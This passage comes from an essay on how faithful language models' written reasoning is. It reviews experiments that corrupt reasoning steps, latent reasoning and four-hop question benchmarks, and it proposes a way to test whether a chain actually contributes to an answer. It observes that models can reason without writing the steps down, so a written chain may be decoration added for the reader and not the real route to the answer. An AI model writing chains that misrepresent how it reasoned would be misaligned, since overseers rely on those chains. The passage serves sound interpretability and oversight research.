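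Developers can also train models to reason without writing out the steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a model reasoning in its hidden states nearly matches the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions, with less computation. As a model gets better at unwritten reasoning, a step missing from its written chain becomes weaker evidence that the model skipped that step.

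### When the task is too hard without writing

One reply is that a written step is still informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a model always fails a question when it has to answer immediately but succeeds after writing out its reasoning, something in the writing must have helped.

Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument. After reasoning, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of their eight tasks. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models also relied less on written reasoning, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier.

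Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide more recent evidence from tasks other than multi-hop question answering. When a model had answered a question correctly, they corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of corruption used on school mathematics differed from those used on the other two. The exam questions and the hard reasoning tasks shared the same kinds, and each kind caused more wrong answers on the hard reasoning tasks.

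Jia and Mu describe easy reasoning as decorative and hard reasoning as load-bearing. I don't think the wrong answers alone show this. Some of the corruptions are confident assertions of a wrong answer, and a model that finds a question hard may be more easily misled by them even if it did not depend on the original step.

An answer that stays the same after a step is corrupted is no easier to interpret. The model may have ignored the corrupted step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, and only in the second case was it using its written reasoning. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other far better, and they classified more cases as ignoring the mistake than the model had under the original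 instructions.

*Omanic* measures how much writing out reasoning steps helps models answer four-hop questions. The questions have four answer options and come without supporting text. GPT-5.4 got 49.2% right when it answered directly and 70.8% with written steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 55.4% to 73.1%. So for at least a fifth of the questions, GPT-5.4 was right with written steps and wrong without them, although chance accounts for some of these cases.

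Written steps seem to help models combine facts they can already recall. When models could answer all four sub-questions separately, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written steps, and writing the steps added 21.9 points. When models failed three of the four sub-questions, written steps did not improve accuracy.

The argument from difficulty is therefore fairly strong for four-hop questions that a model fails without writing out its reasoning. It is much weaker for two-hop questions, because Gemini 3 Pro could answer most of Greenblatt's from memory and many HotpotQA questions don't require both hops. If a model can name Temple's post immediately, the sentence "Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer" may be an accurate record of its reasoning or a remark it added for the reader, and we can't tell which from the difficulty of the question.

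An experimenter can test whether a chain contributes to a model's answer by first having the model answer the question several times without writing one. If the model keeps failing and then succeeds with a chain, the chain helped. Inserting a mistake into the first hop can show whether that step mattered. The result applies only to the model tested, because a later model may not need to write the step down.
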